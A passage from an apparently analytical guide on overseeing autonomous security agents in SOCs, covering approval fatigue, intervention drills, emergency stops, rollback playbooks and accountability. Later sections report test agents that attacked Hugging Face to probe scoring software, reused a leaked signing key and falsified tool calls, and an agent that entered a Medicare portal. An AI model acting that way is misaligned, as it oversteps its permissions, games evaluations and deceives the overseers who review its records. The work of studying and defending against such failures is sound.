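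In the migration case, the most useful change would be to give the agent the calendar entry for the approved migration. The SOC could run the case 20 times with the entry and 20 times without it. If the agent asks to isolate the server in 19 runs without the entry and 3 runs with it, connecting the calendar would probably prevent the same mistake. If it still asks in 17 runs with the entry, the difference from 19 could easily be chance, and the SOC would need a rule outside the model to stop the command. A single run of each version could not distinguish these outcomes, because the agent's verdict varies between runs even when the input is the same.

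The test can mislead. If the SIEM result and the original alert both describe the renaming, removing one may change nothing, even though the agent relied on both. Removing only one also creates a contradictory case, and the agent may react to the contradiction. In the clinical study, a second model filtered out contradictory records, but that model could also make mistakes.

A verdict may also rest on what the model learned in training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) gives this as one reason fact-checking models often keep their verdicts after losing the supporting evidence. A SOC agent that has learned to associate a file name with ransomware might likewise keep its ransomware verdict without the evidence that supported it.

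The SOC also needs the model version that made the original decision, because testing a replacement shows only how the replacement behaves. The provider may have withdrawn the original version. Testing ten pieces of evidence separately, with 20 runs for each and 20 unchanged runs for comparison, takes 220 runs. That is too many for every alert, but reasonable after an outage or before a new version of the agent is allowed to act alone.

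## Human supervision without per-step approval

No test covers every case an agent will encounter, so people still have to supervise an agent that acts alone. They can approve each action, approve a plan, watch the agent live or review its work afterwards. These options differ mainly in whether a person can stop a mistake before it does harm.

### What each arrangement can prevent

| Arrangement | What a person can prevent | What a person can only discover later | In the migration case |
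|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Any action the analyst recognises as wrong | Mistakes the analyst approved; attacks the agent dismissed | An analyst who knew about the migration could have refused the isolation |
| Approval of a plan | Steps and targets outside the plan | A wrong step that the plan allows | An analyst could have required a calendar check before any isolation |
| Live monitoring with power to intervene | Slow actions, and later steps in a run | Fast actions that have already taken effect | An analyst had 41 seconds to cancel the isolation |
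| Review afterwards | Repeats of the same mistake | Every mistake in the run under review | A reviewer could have found the missing calendar check after the outage |

Even requiring human approval for every action won't catch an attack that the agent wrongly dismisses, because the agent proposes no action for a person to approve or reject. Only monitoring or later review can find that mistake.

In the trace of the migration case, 41 seconds passed between the model's request to isolate the server and the isolation itself. An analyst would have had to notice the request, remember the migration and cancel the command in that time. A SOC could give analysts more time by holding certain commands for two minutes before running them, unless someone cancels them. The delay would help only if someone was watching, and it would also give a real intruder two more minutes.

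### When approval becomes a habit

Suppose a SOC's agents propose 1,000 actions a day and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 50 hours of work a day, so more than two analysts would have to be on duty around the clock, doing nothing else. If the action policy sends only 5% to a person, the work falls to 2.5 hours a day.

Analysts could also get through all 1,000 requests in 2.5 hours by spending nine seconds on each. The log would then show that a person approved every action, even though nobody can check a change calendar and a server's owner in nine seconds. People who see too many requests stop examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

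NIST compares approval fatigue with an attack on multi-factor login in which an attacker who has a user's password sends repeated prompts to the user's phone until the user taps "approve". An agent that asks too often can similarly train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The approval is then no longer evidence that a person made the decision. Ordinary work is enough to cause this, but an intruder might also cause it deliberately by setting off dozens of harmless alerts before the one that matters.

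Sending reviewers fewer requests helps only if those requests include the actions that need review. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, a random 5% sample would include an average of 0.5 wrong actions. A policy that selects actions by their possible damage might include eight of the ten.

A high approval rate is also hard to interpret, because a rate of 98% could mean that the agent is very accurate or that analysts have stopped reading the requests. A SOC can find out which by mixing in test requests that are clearly wrong and that the enforcement point will never carry out. If analysts approve 6 of 20 test requests, their approval is weak protection. Managers should tell analysts about the tests and use the results to change the number or design of requests before blaming anyone.

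Approving a plan instead of each step reduces the number of requests. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce fatigue. In a SOC, a plan might let the agent isolate up to three staff laptops linked to one alert during the next hour if it finds two independent signs of an attack on each. The enforcement point would compare every command with the plan. A vague plan such as "contain the threat" would leave all the decisions to the agent. Even a precise plan can become outdated as the agent finds new evidence, so the approval should lapse when the facts behind it change.

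Agents can also ask people for information, and NIST warns that they may ask for passwords. An analyst who answers an agent's questions all day might supply one, especially if text an attacker planted prompted the question. The software that relays these questions should therefore reject credentials.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

People who work with agents every day tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

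The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the change may only reflect users adjusting their settings.

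In a sample of interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures do not show how many harmful actions the users missed.

The agent also paused to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This adds some protection, though Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent that doesn't ask because its confidence is high is harder for a SOC to supervise. In the invented record of the migration decision, the agent reported 93% confidence.

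People were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data support the claim that users move away from such approval, but not the claim that the results are equally safe. Software development is also unusually easy to supervise because a developer can test code before releasing it, whereas when an agent isolates a server, customers may notice before the supervisor does.

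### Analysts working with AI

Analysts at eSentire, a security company that monitors its customers' systems, used AI mostly for small, well-defined questions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 of these analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months up to March 2024. About 31% of the queries asked the model to explain, analyse or write commands, 22% to write or edit text, and 11% to help with code. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 formed a low-usage group.

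Analysts asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of requests, according to SecurityBrief UK. Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts kept the important decisions for themselves. The set-up may have encouraged this. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems and analysts could not give it confidential data, so it could hardly have judged most alerts. The researchers also didn't assess whether its answers were right, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cautions that usage figures do not measure the quality of investigations. On its page *AI cybersecurity study*, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, announces a follow-up with two years of data.

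The companion in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* is closer to a modern SOC agent. It searches the SOC's systems by itself and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation, but its tools cannot change anything. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts at a university SOC filed on 108 tickets in 2026.

| Part of the companion's draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it |
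|---|---|
| At least some of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommendation | 69% |

The analysts clearly did not accept all of the companion's output, and they often had local knowledge that it lacked. The companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one kind of network tunnel, which is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

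Almost all the corrections made the response milder. On 34 tickets the analysts deleted the recommended action, and they never added or strengthened one. Since most alerts are harmless, these deletions may all have been right. But no independent reviewer checked the verdicts, so the study cannot show whether analysts also overruled correct warnings or accepted reports that missed an attack. On 26 tickets they deleted the companion's stated uncertainty, so later readers see a report that sounds more certain than the evidence justified.

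The study also suggests how to make approval less of a formality. Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks, before its reports included screenshots of the lookups, and on 105 in the following two months. Screenshots come from the original source, and the text-only model could not invent them. They let an analyst check a claim quickly, but they cannot show that the agent missed a search, so an approval request should also list missing evidence. Kang and colleagues would add the affected assets, the likely consequences, the agent's uncertainty and whether the SOC can undo the action.

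### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Neither study measures over-reliance (automation bias), the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Measuring it would require deliberately giving analysts some wrong answers and counting how many they accept. Most of the relevant research concerns other kinds of decision. Singh and colleagues review some of it and report that AI suggestions can speed up decisions but may also increase over-reliance. Delaying the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance, but people may then ignore good advice.

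*It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a comparison by Kramer and colleagues that involved 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Working with the AI could reduce analysts' effort and make summaries more readable and consistent. These findings are a reason to keep people involved, but they don't show how well people catch errors after months of routine approval.

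Evidence on loss of skill is weaker still. Neither SOC study tested the analysts later without AI, so the studies do not show whether staff will stay able to take over. The concern is reasonable, because analysts learn to recognise attacks partly by working through ordinary alerts. Students at the university SOC stay for one or two years, and a student who mainly reviewed finished reports would get much less of that practice.

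A SOC can test for both problems itself. It could have analysts judge some cases before they see the agent's verdict, and occasionally give them a report with a planted error. Once a month, each analyst could investigate a few old cases without the agent. If analysts' accuracy on these cases falls over a year, managers should return some routine work to them, even if the agent does it well.

### Whether a person could intervene in time

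Live monitoring works only if someone can act quickly enough. Kang and colleagues include a measure of this in SecODD, called intervention probability:

intervention probability = P(a qualified person overrides the action within the time limit, given the agent's control state and the time)

They propose estimating it from three sources: logs of when people acknowledged alerts, the availability of the override channels, and confirmation that someone qualified is on call. They do not specify how to combine these. One simple way is to multiply probabilities, each of which assumes that the conditions above it hold. The numbers here are invented:

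| | Weekday afternoon | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| The override channel works | 99% | 99% |
| A qualified person is available | 98% | 85% |
| That person notices the mistake and overrides it in time | 90% | 60% |
| Intervention probability | 87% | 50% |

An average over the week would hide the weakness at night. A SOC with these figures could let the agent isolate servers in the afternoon but only propose isolation at 3 a.m.

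The third row is the hardest to estimate. An acknowledgement log records only that someone clicked on an alert, and people can click without understanding it. Kang and colleagues likewise count a dashboard as oversight only if a qualified person can understand the agent's action and override it in time.

Unannounced drills give better evidence than drills in which a manager tells the analyst to press the override button, which test only whether the button works. The SOC could have the agent isolate a spare server that looks like a production machine, and time how long the analyst on duty takes to recognise the mistake and reconnect the server. If analysts succeed within the time limit in 34 of 40 drills, the estimated success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%.

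SecODD's usual test is whether the 95th percentile of override times is within the limit. A SOC applying it has to count unanswered drills. If analysts responded within five minutes in 36 of 40 drills and never responded in the other four, a percentile based only on the answered drills would look excellent, even though the intervention probability would be at most 90%.

Service owners should set the time limit for overrides according to how long the service can be offline. In the migration case, the analyst reconnected the server about 47 minutes after it was isolated, which would meet a one-hour limit but not a 15-minute one. Neither limit would have prevented the outage. If an action does its damage in seconds, a SOC needs approval beforehand or a policy check.

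### Reviewing a random sample

Supervisors can estimate how often an agent is wrong by reviewing a random sample of its past cases. If reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the SOC can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The reason is that an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would produce 300 correct cases in a row only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

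This assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80%, the same clean sample supports a limit of about 1.25%. Reviewers who see the agent's verdict first may catch fewer, so they should reach their own verdict before reading it. Reviewing 300 cases would take 375 hours at 75 minutes each, the time for a thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey. A SOC could spread the work over several months, but a new model, a changed instruction or a new kind of attack during that time can make the earlier cases a poor guide.

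Even an agent that dismisses every alert could pass a review of 300 random alerts. If one alert in 1,000 belongs to an attack, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no attacks and every dismissal in it is correct. The SOC should therefore sample containment actions and dismissed alerts separately. To measure missed attacks, it can add simulated attacks to the queue and count how many the agent dismisses, though the result applies only to attacks like the simulated ones.

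### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check every case with little compute, and *SENTINEL-RL* uses a critic agent to do this before reversible containment. The check helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 actions and a reviewing model normally catches 80% of mistakes. At that rate, 10 remain. But suppose 30 of the 50 arise because neither model can see the change calendar. The reviewer then misses all 30 and catches 16 of the other 20, so 34 remain. Text planted in a log could have a similar effect if both models read it.

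Using a reviewer model from another provider may reduce shared errors, but similar training data could still give both models similar tendencies. Giving the reviewer different evidence is probably more useful. It could receive the change calendar and the company's own record of the server, but no text that an attacker could have written. It should also work without the first agent's reasoning, as the reviewer does in the redesigned system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

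The SOC should measure how many known mistakes the reviewing model catches, rather than its overall accuracy. Analysts also need to review some cases in which both models agreed, because the reviewing model won't flag errors that both models make.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

These measurements can help a SOC decide when to give an agent more autonomy. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" for network and IT agents. For each level of autonomy, it sets out the tools an agent may use, the evidence it must have, the independent checks it must pass, and the limits on each run. It also covers gradual rollout, rollback and auditing. The contract is their own synthesis, and they do not present it as tested.

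A SOC could begin in shadow mode, in which the agent decides what it would do but cannot act, and compare its decisions with those of analysts who have not seen them. Later steps might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Proposed change | Evidence before the change | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent isolate staff laptops alone during office hours | No wrong isolation in 300 shadow-mode cases; analysts override in time in at least 36 of 40 drills | Five wrong isolations in 300, or one of a computer outside the permitted class |
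| Extend this to nights | The same result in 40 night drills | Failed drills, or no qualified person on call |
| Add test servers | A separate sample of test-server cases | A new model version, until the agent passes again |

Each row covers one change, because an agent's good record with laptops is weak evidence of how it will handle servers. Past approvals should not count as evidence unless test requests have shown that analysts were reading the requests they approved.

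A SOC also needs a threshold for withdrawing an agent's permission. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, which may be acceptable for laptops, has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 cases. A SOC that withdrew permission after any mistake would keep switching off a good agent. At that error rate, five or more mistakes in 300 cases would happen only about 2% of the time, so they are good evidence that something has changed. A serious mistake, such as isolating a server the agent had no permission to touch, should lead to immediate withdrawal regardless of the number of mistakes.

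An intruder may cause false alarms shortly before an attack to get the agent's autonomy withdrawn. The SOC should therefore return the agent to proposing actions, page an analyst and look for the cause of the errors. It also needs enough people to take over. If the agents had been carrying out 950 actions a day on their own, returning those actions to analysts at three minutes each would add 47.5 hours of work a day. A SOC without that capacity will be under pressure to leave a faulty agent running, so it should decide beforehand which work it can postpone.

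## Stopping an agent, reversing its actions and investigating what happened

A SOC can often withdraw an agent's autonomy gradually, but sometimes it has to stop the agent at once. Suppose in the migration case the analyst on duty realises at 03:40 that the agent has misread the renaming. By then the agent has also sent the EDR requests to isolate three laptops that are switched off, and it has started a second agent to look for the supposed intruder.

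### An emergency stop in order

The analyst could stop both agents in this order:

1. Block new actions. The analyst sets the enforcement point to refuse every command from the agent that would change a system. This works whatever the model does next. Typing "stop" to the agent is not enough, because the model may misread the message or receive it only after its next step.
2. Cancel queued actions. An EDR may hold an isolation command for a laptop that is off and run it when the laptop next connects, hours after the agent has stopped.
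3. Halt sub-agents, meaning agents that the first agent started. The trace should identify them. Each may have its own credentials and its own queue.
4. Revoke the credentials of all these agents, and replace any other key they could have read.
5. Preserve the evidence. The analyst pauses the agent's computer and copies its memory, instructions and working files before anyone restarts it. The logging software needs its own credentials, because otherwise step 4 could cut off the end of the trace.
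6. Hand open investigations to people, with a list of every containment action still in force. If the agent had 40 investigations open and each took a person 75 minutes, this would be 50 hours of work, so the list should start with the most urgent.

The stop reverses nothing. The application server stays offline until someone reconnects it.

Steps 3 and 4 can be harder than they look, as OpenAI found when it shut down the test agents (not SOC agents) that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version still running with little traffic. A SOC should therefore check the EDR's and the issuer's logs for activity after a stop, instead of relying on a list of the agents it believes it stopped.

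Keys can also still work after the agents that took them are gone. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Anyone who holds a signing key can create new credentials as fast as a SOC revokes the old ones, so the SOC has to replace the key.

### Why revoked credentials can keep working

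When a SOC revokes an agent's identity, the issuer stops granting it new tokens, but tokens the agent already holds may keep working. Many systems check a token's signature, audience and expiry time without contacting the issuer, and revocation changes none of these. If the agent received a one-hour token at 03:00 and the SOC revoked its identity at 03:10, the EDR could accept the token for another 50 minutes.

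The EDR could check each token with the issuer every time an agent uses it. This would close the gap, but it would slow each request and make the EDR depend on the issuer during an attack. With the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, the company instead sets up a channel in advance between its identity system and the EDR. When the SOC revokes the agent, the identity system sends a signed message identifying the agent and the event, such as the end of its session. The EDR checks the signature and can then refuse the agent's remaining tokens. This shortens the gap from 50 minutes to the time it takes for the message to arrive and the EDR to act on it.

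The framework delivers the message, but the response depends on the receiving product, and a product that does not support it will keep working as before. The message must also contain an identifier that the product recognises. Suppose an agent uses a token on an analyst's behalf, and the EDR stores only the analyst's name from that token. A message about the agent may then match nothing, and a message about the analyst would lock out the person trying to stop the agent. Messages can also arrive late, so the SOC still needs short-lived tokens.

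An emergency stop should also clear any saved "allow" decisions, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit.

Most of this matters less if the enforcement point holds the EDR credential, because the agent then has no EDR token to misuse. The SOC can measure the remaining delay by revoking a test agent's access and having the agent try a harmless command every ten seconds until a tool rejects it.

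### Stopping a defender during an attack

Stopping a faulty agent during a real attack can cost more than letting it make mistakes. Suppose ransomware is spreading among staff laptops and the agent isolates nine laptops an hour, three of them healthy. Using the earlier invented costs of 200 for a needless isolation and 20,000 for a delay in isolating an infected laptop, the agent's mistakes cost 600 an hour. If the SOC stops the agent and analysts can isolate only four of the six infected laptops in time, the other two cost 40,000 an hour. The agent should therefore keep working on laptops, even though a third of its isolations are wrong. Mistakenly isolating the production server just once would cost 400,000 and reverse that result.

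The SOC should therefore be able to stop one kind of action at a time. For example, it could withdraw the agent's authority over servers but still let it act on laptops and search logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend designing agents to keep some functions when others fail. Fixed playbooks can also cover the clearest cases while the agent is off.

This reasoning fails if an attacker controls the agent. Such an agent could reconnect infected laptops or isolate the SOC's own computers, and its past error rate would not predict its next action. The SOC should then stop the agent completely and accept the slower response, but it has to bring people in immediately. OpenAI reports that its test agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. A SOC that stopped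 its agent in the evening and left the queue until morning could miss an entire attack.

The opposite error, letting an agent run too long, also occurred in OpenAI's case. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the test agents' activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to a security evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The activity continued until an internal service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

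OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, is more critical and finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. A SOC can reduce the risk of a similar misjudgement by writing down in advance which events require a stop, and by letting any analyst on duty order one without a manager's permission. Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it, because a team can fix the flaw the agent used without learning why it went looking for one, and the agent may find another on its next run.

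Returning to an earlier version of the agent is a quick way to restart, but it helps only if a recent change caused the fault.

### How well each action reverses

The fewer lasting effects an action has, the less the SOC loses by stopping the agent late.

| Action | What the SOC can restore | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantining an email | The message | A deadline the recipient missed |
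| Isolating a computer | The network connection | Business during the outage |
| Disabling an account | Access | Jobs that failed while the account was off |
| Ending a session | Nothing directly; the user or program signs in again | Unsaved work |
| Revoking credentials across a company | Access, after every user and program has new credentials | Hours or days of work |
| Stopping a program | The program, by restarting it | Evidence in the computer's memory |
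| Deleting a file or log | A copy, if one exists | Everything recorded since that copy |

Deleting evidence is the worst case, because the SOC may need it to find out what else went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. An agent has little reason to delete evidence during containment, so this rule should rarely delay anything urgent.

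Permission to take an action does not always include permission to undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a consumer AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. A SOC should check that someone on every shift has permission to reconnect a computer before it lets an agent isolate one.

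The SOC also needs a record of the state before the agent acted. Suppose an agent disables 50 accounts, three of which the company had already disabled because their owners had left. A rollback that enabled all 50 would restore access for three former employees.

### Rolling back the migration case

Reconnecting the server is only part of the repair, because the agent also ended the open sessions and froze the service account. Kang and colleagues recommend that a rollback playbook list the conditions before and after the rollback, the dependencies, the permissions needed, the order of recovery and how to verify the result. For this case, it might contain these steps:

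| Step | Why it comes at this point | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the migration with its owner | Reconnecting a server that really had ransomware could spread it | A sample of renamed files opens normally and matches the migration plan |
| 2. Withdraw the agent's authority over this server | Further renaming could set off the same alert, and the agent could isolate the server again | The enforcement point refuses a test command |
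| 3. Pause the migration and direct customers to a maintenance page | Customers should not reach a half-working service | The owner has a list of finished and unfinished files |
| 4. Unfreeze the service account | Without it, the application would fail to log in, and repeated failures could lock the account again | The account has the permissions it had before 03:05 |
| 5. Reconnect the server | The application needs the network to reach its database | The server and the database can exchange data |
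| 6. Restart the application | The ended sessions will not come back by themselves | The application has opened new sessions |
| 7. Finish the migration or undo it | The owner knows whether the application can run with some files still unmoved | No file is missing or duplicated |
| 8. Let customers return | Everything the service depends on now works | A test order goes through from start to finish |

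The agent should not decide when to begin this rollback, because it still has the evidence that misled it. A person can make that decision and leave the routine steps to a fixed playbook.

The example also shows why the server's reconnection time is a poor measure of recovery. In the invented decision record, the analyst reconnected the server at 03:52. If the remaining steps took until 04:15, customers had no service for about 70 minutes, rather than the 47 minutes to reconnection. Kang and colleagues measure recovery from the start of the rollback to the return of a safe state, which would be 35 minutes if the analyst began at 03:40. A SOC needs both figures, because the rollback time shows how well the playbook works, while the 70 minutes also include the delay before anyone noticed the mistake.

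### Rehearsing the stop and the rollback

A playbook that worked in March may fail in June because someone has moved the application to another database. Kang and colleagues want every reversible action to have a rehearsed rollback. If the rehearsal fails or exceeds the time limit, the agent loses its authority to act alone until a new test succeeds. The rule is strict but sensible, because isolating a system is not reversible in practice if nobody can undo it in time. For high-impact actions, they ask for a documented fallback that keeps the risk as low as possible, such as running the service from a spare server.

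They also want an operator to be able to halt an agent through at least two independent channels. If each channel fails 5% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail 0.25% of the time. But if both channels need the company's login service, and that service is down 2% of the time, the operator will be unable to stop the agent at least 2% of the time.

The agent's own actions may prevent people from stopping it. In Kang and colleagues' second scenario, an agent locks out users across a company, and those users could include the people able to stop it. The SOC therefore needs an emergency account that no agent can disable. An intruder could also use that account or the stop control to switch off the defence, so every use of either should create a log entry and page an analyst.

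A useful drill begins with a test agent that has a sub-agent running and a command queued for a computer that is off. The operator orders a stop, and a colleague counts the actions recorded in the EDR's own log after the stop. The colleague then switches the computer on, because the queued command may not run until then. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend testing the procedures for handling a compromised agent, which should include replacing keys.

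### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

After stopping an agent, the SOC has to find out what happened. Two cases from 2026 show how far records can help, although neither involved a SOC agent. Public information about SOC agents' failures is likely to be incomplete. A company has little reason to publicise an outage that its own security agent caused, and if the agent used an analyst's account, the company may not know that an agent was responsible.

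Records from both companies established that OpenAI's test agents were behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its test agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and that one of OpenAI's server names appeared in its investigation. Hugging Face later published a timeline of 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

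Hugging Face's records could not show why the agents had attacked. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to find out in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of an improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from the copy of the board. They could follow how plans spread by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

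They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. This explanation relies on what the agents wrote, so it has the same weakness as any stated reason, but hundreds of agents' messages and actions are better evidence than one agent's account.

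The investigators also tested how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Many of the missing records were lost because resets of the agents' computing environments erased recent history. A SOC that stops an agent by resetting its computer could lose evidence in the same way.

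The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they could have determined this from an earlier copy stored out of the agents' reach.

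Other uncertainties came from the analysis. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They could not explain why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July. Because most transcripts were too long for people to read, the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but were not confident they would have detected it. A SOC that uses one agent to investigate another should check the important findings against the original logs.

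OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, and METR agreed to leave out the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. A full investigation would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which METR thinks could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

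### The delayed discovery in the Medicare case

Records can also reveal an incident long after it happened. In June an OpenAI research agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* places it early on 19 June, Australian time, which is the same moment. Its timeline uses documents that the government released in November:

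| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |

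OpenAI discovered the access by reviewing stored records of billions of training and evaluation runs. Without those records, the incident might never have come to light, because the government's own systems had not detected it. The prime minister said an investigation would examine why they had not, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The records did not lead to a quick response. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report what it had documented, and it sent the report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia took another five days to confirm the flaw and close the portal. A company that lets outside agents into its systems should give the agents' operators a phone number that is answered at any hour.

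OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency's security team still searched the agency's own logs for anything the email had left out. That search was still under way on 18 September, when the relevant entries were three months old. An organisation that deleted such logs after 60 days would have had only OpenAI's account to rely on.

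## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

Once investigators know what an agent did, the company has to determine who is responsible. In the migration case, up to six parties could have influenced the server's isolation. The company deployed the agent, and a SOC supervisor oversaw it. A vendor built the agent, perhaps on another provider's language model. An outside security contractor may have watched the alerts at night, and a cloud or identity provider issued credentials and kept some of the logs.

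### Dividing responsibility for one action

SecODD records each party's role, authority and duties, and the evidence of whether it met those duties. Kang and colleagues fill in this record for the vendor, the contractor, and the deploying organisation, which they treat as one party with its SOC supervisor. The version below separates the supervisor from the organisation and adds the model provider and the cloud or identity provider.

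| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence after the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | Sets the agent's limits and can suspend it | Keep the limits up to date with planned changes | Versions of the action policy; change calendar |
| SOC supervisor | Can override or stop the agent | Respond in time; rehearse overrides and rollbacks | Acknowledgement logs; drill records |
| Agent vendor | Can update the agent or withdraw a faulty playbook | Test the agent within its stated limits; disclose known weaknesses | Test reports; version history |
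| Model provider | Can change or withdraw the model | Announce changes | The model version that answered at 03:04 |
| Outside security contractor | Can hold actions that await approval | Monitor as agreed; preserve logs | Escalation log |
| Cloud or identity provider | Can issue and revoke credentials | Deliver complete logs | Token and access logs |

Kang and colleagues find the company mainly at fault. They also fault the supplier for an agent that was too sensitive to changes in its data, and the infrastructure provider for how it delivered logs. Faulting the infrastructure provider is odd, because they also assume that the evidence in this case was complete.

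### Seven conditions for due care

SecODD also lists seven conditions that a company can use to show it took due care. Kang and colleagues call the list a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" but state that it gives no legal immunity. SecODD is a research proposal, so no court or regulator has to accept it.

| Condition | What the company has to show | The migration case |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | A versioned statement of where the agent may act, with a list of forbidden actions | The statement existed but left out the migration |
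| Human oversight | Advance authorisation and timely review of high-impact actions | Matters if freezing the service account counts as high-impact |
| Independent evaluation | Simulated attacks and shadow-mode tests within the domain | A test with a bulk migration could have exposed the fault |
| Tamper-evident log | Inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides | Assumed to pass |
| Update integrity | Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline | Not at issue |
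| Working override | Several override channels and regular rehearsals | Assumed to pass |
| Incident reporting | Reports to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | Depends on what the company did next |

A company can meet the first condition with a careful document that still omits the one circumstance that matters, as happened here.

### The accountability formula

Kang and colleagues combine these ideas in a score for how strongly an action counts against the deploying organisation:

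score = *α* × *O* + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × *V*

*O* is 1 if the action was outside the agent's declared domain and 0 if it was inside. *P* is the intervention probability, the chance of a timely override. *V* is 1 if the company materially failed one of the seven conditions. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are a policy choice, and Kang and colleagues say each sector would have to calibrate them. The score guides an investigation and does not calculate damages.

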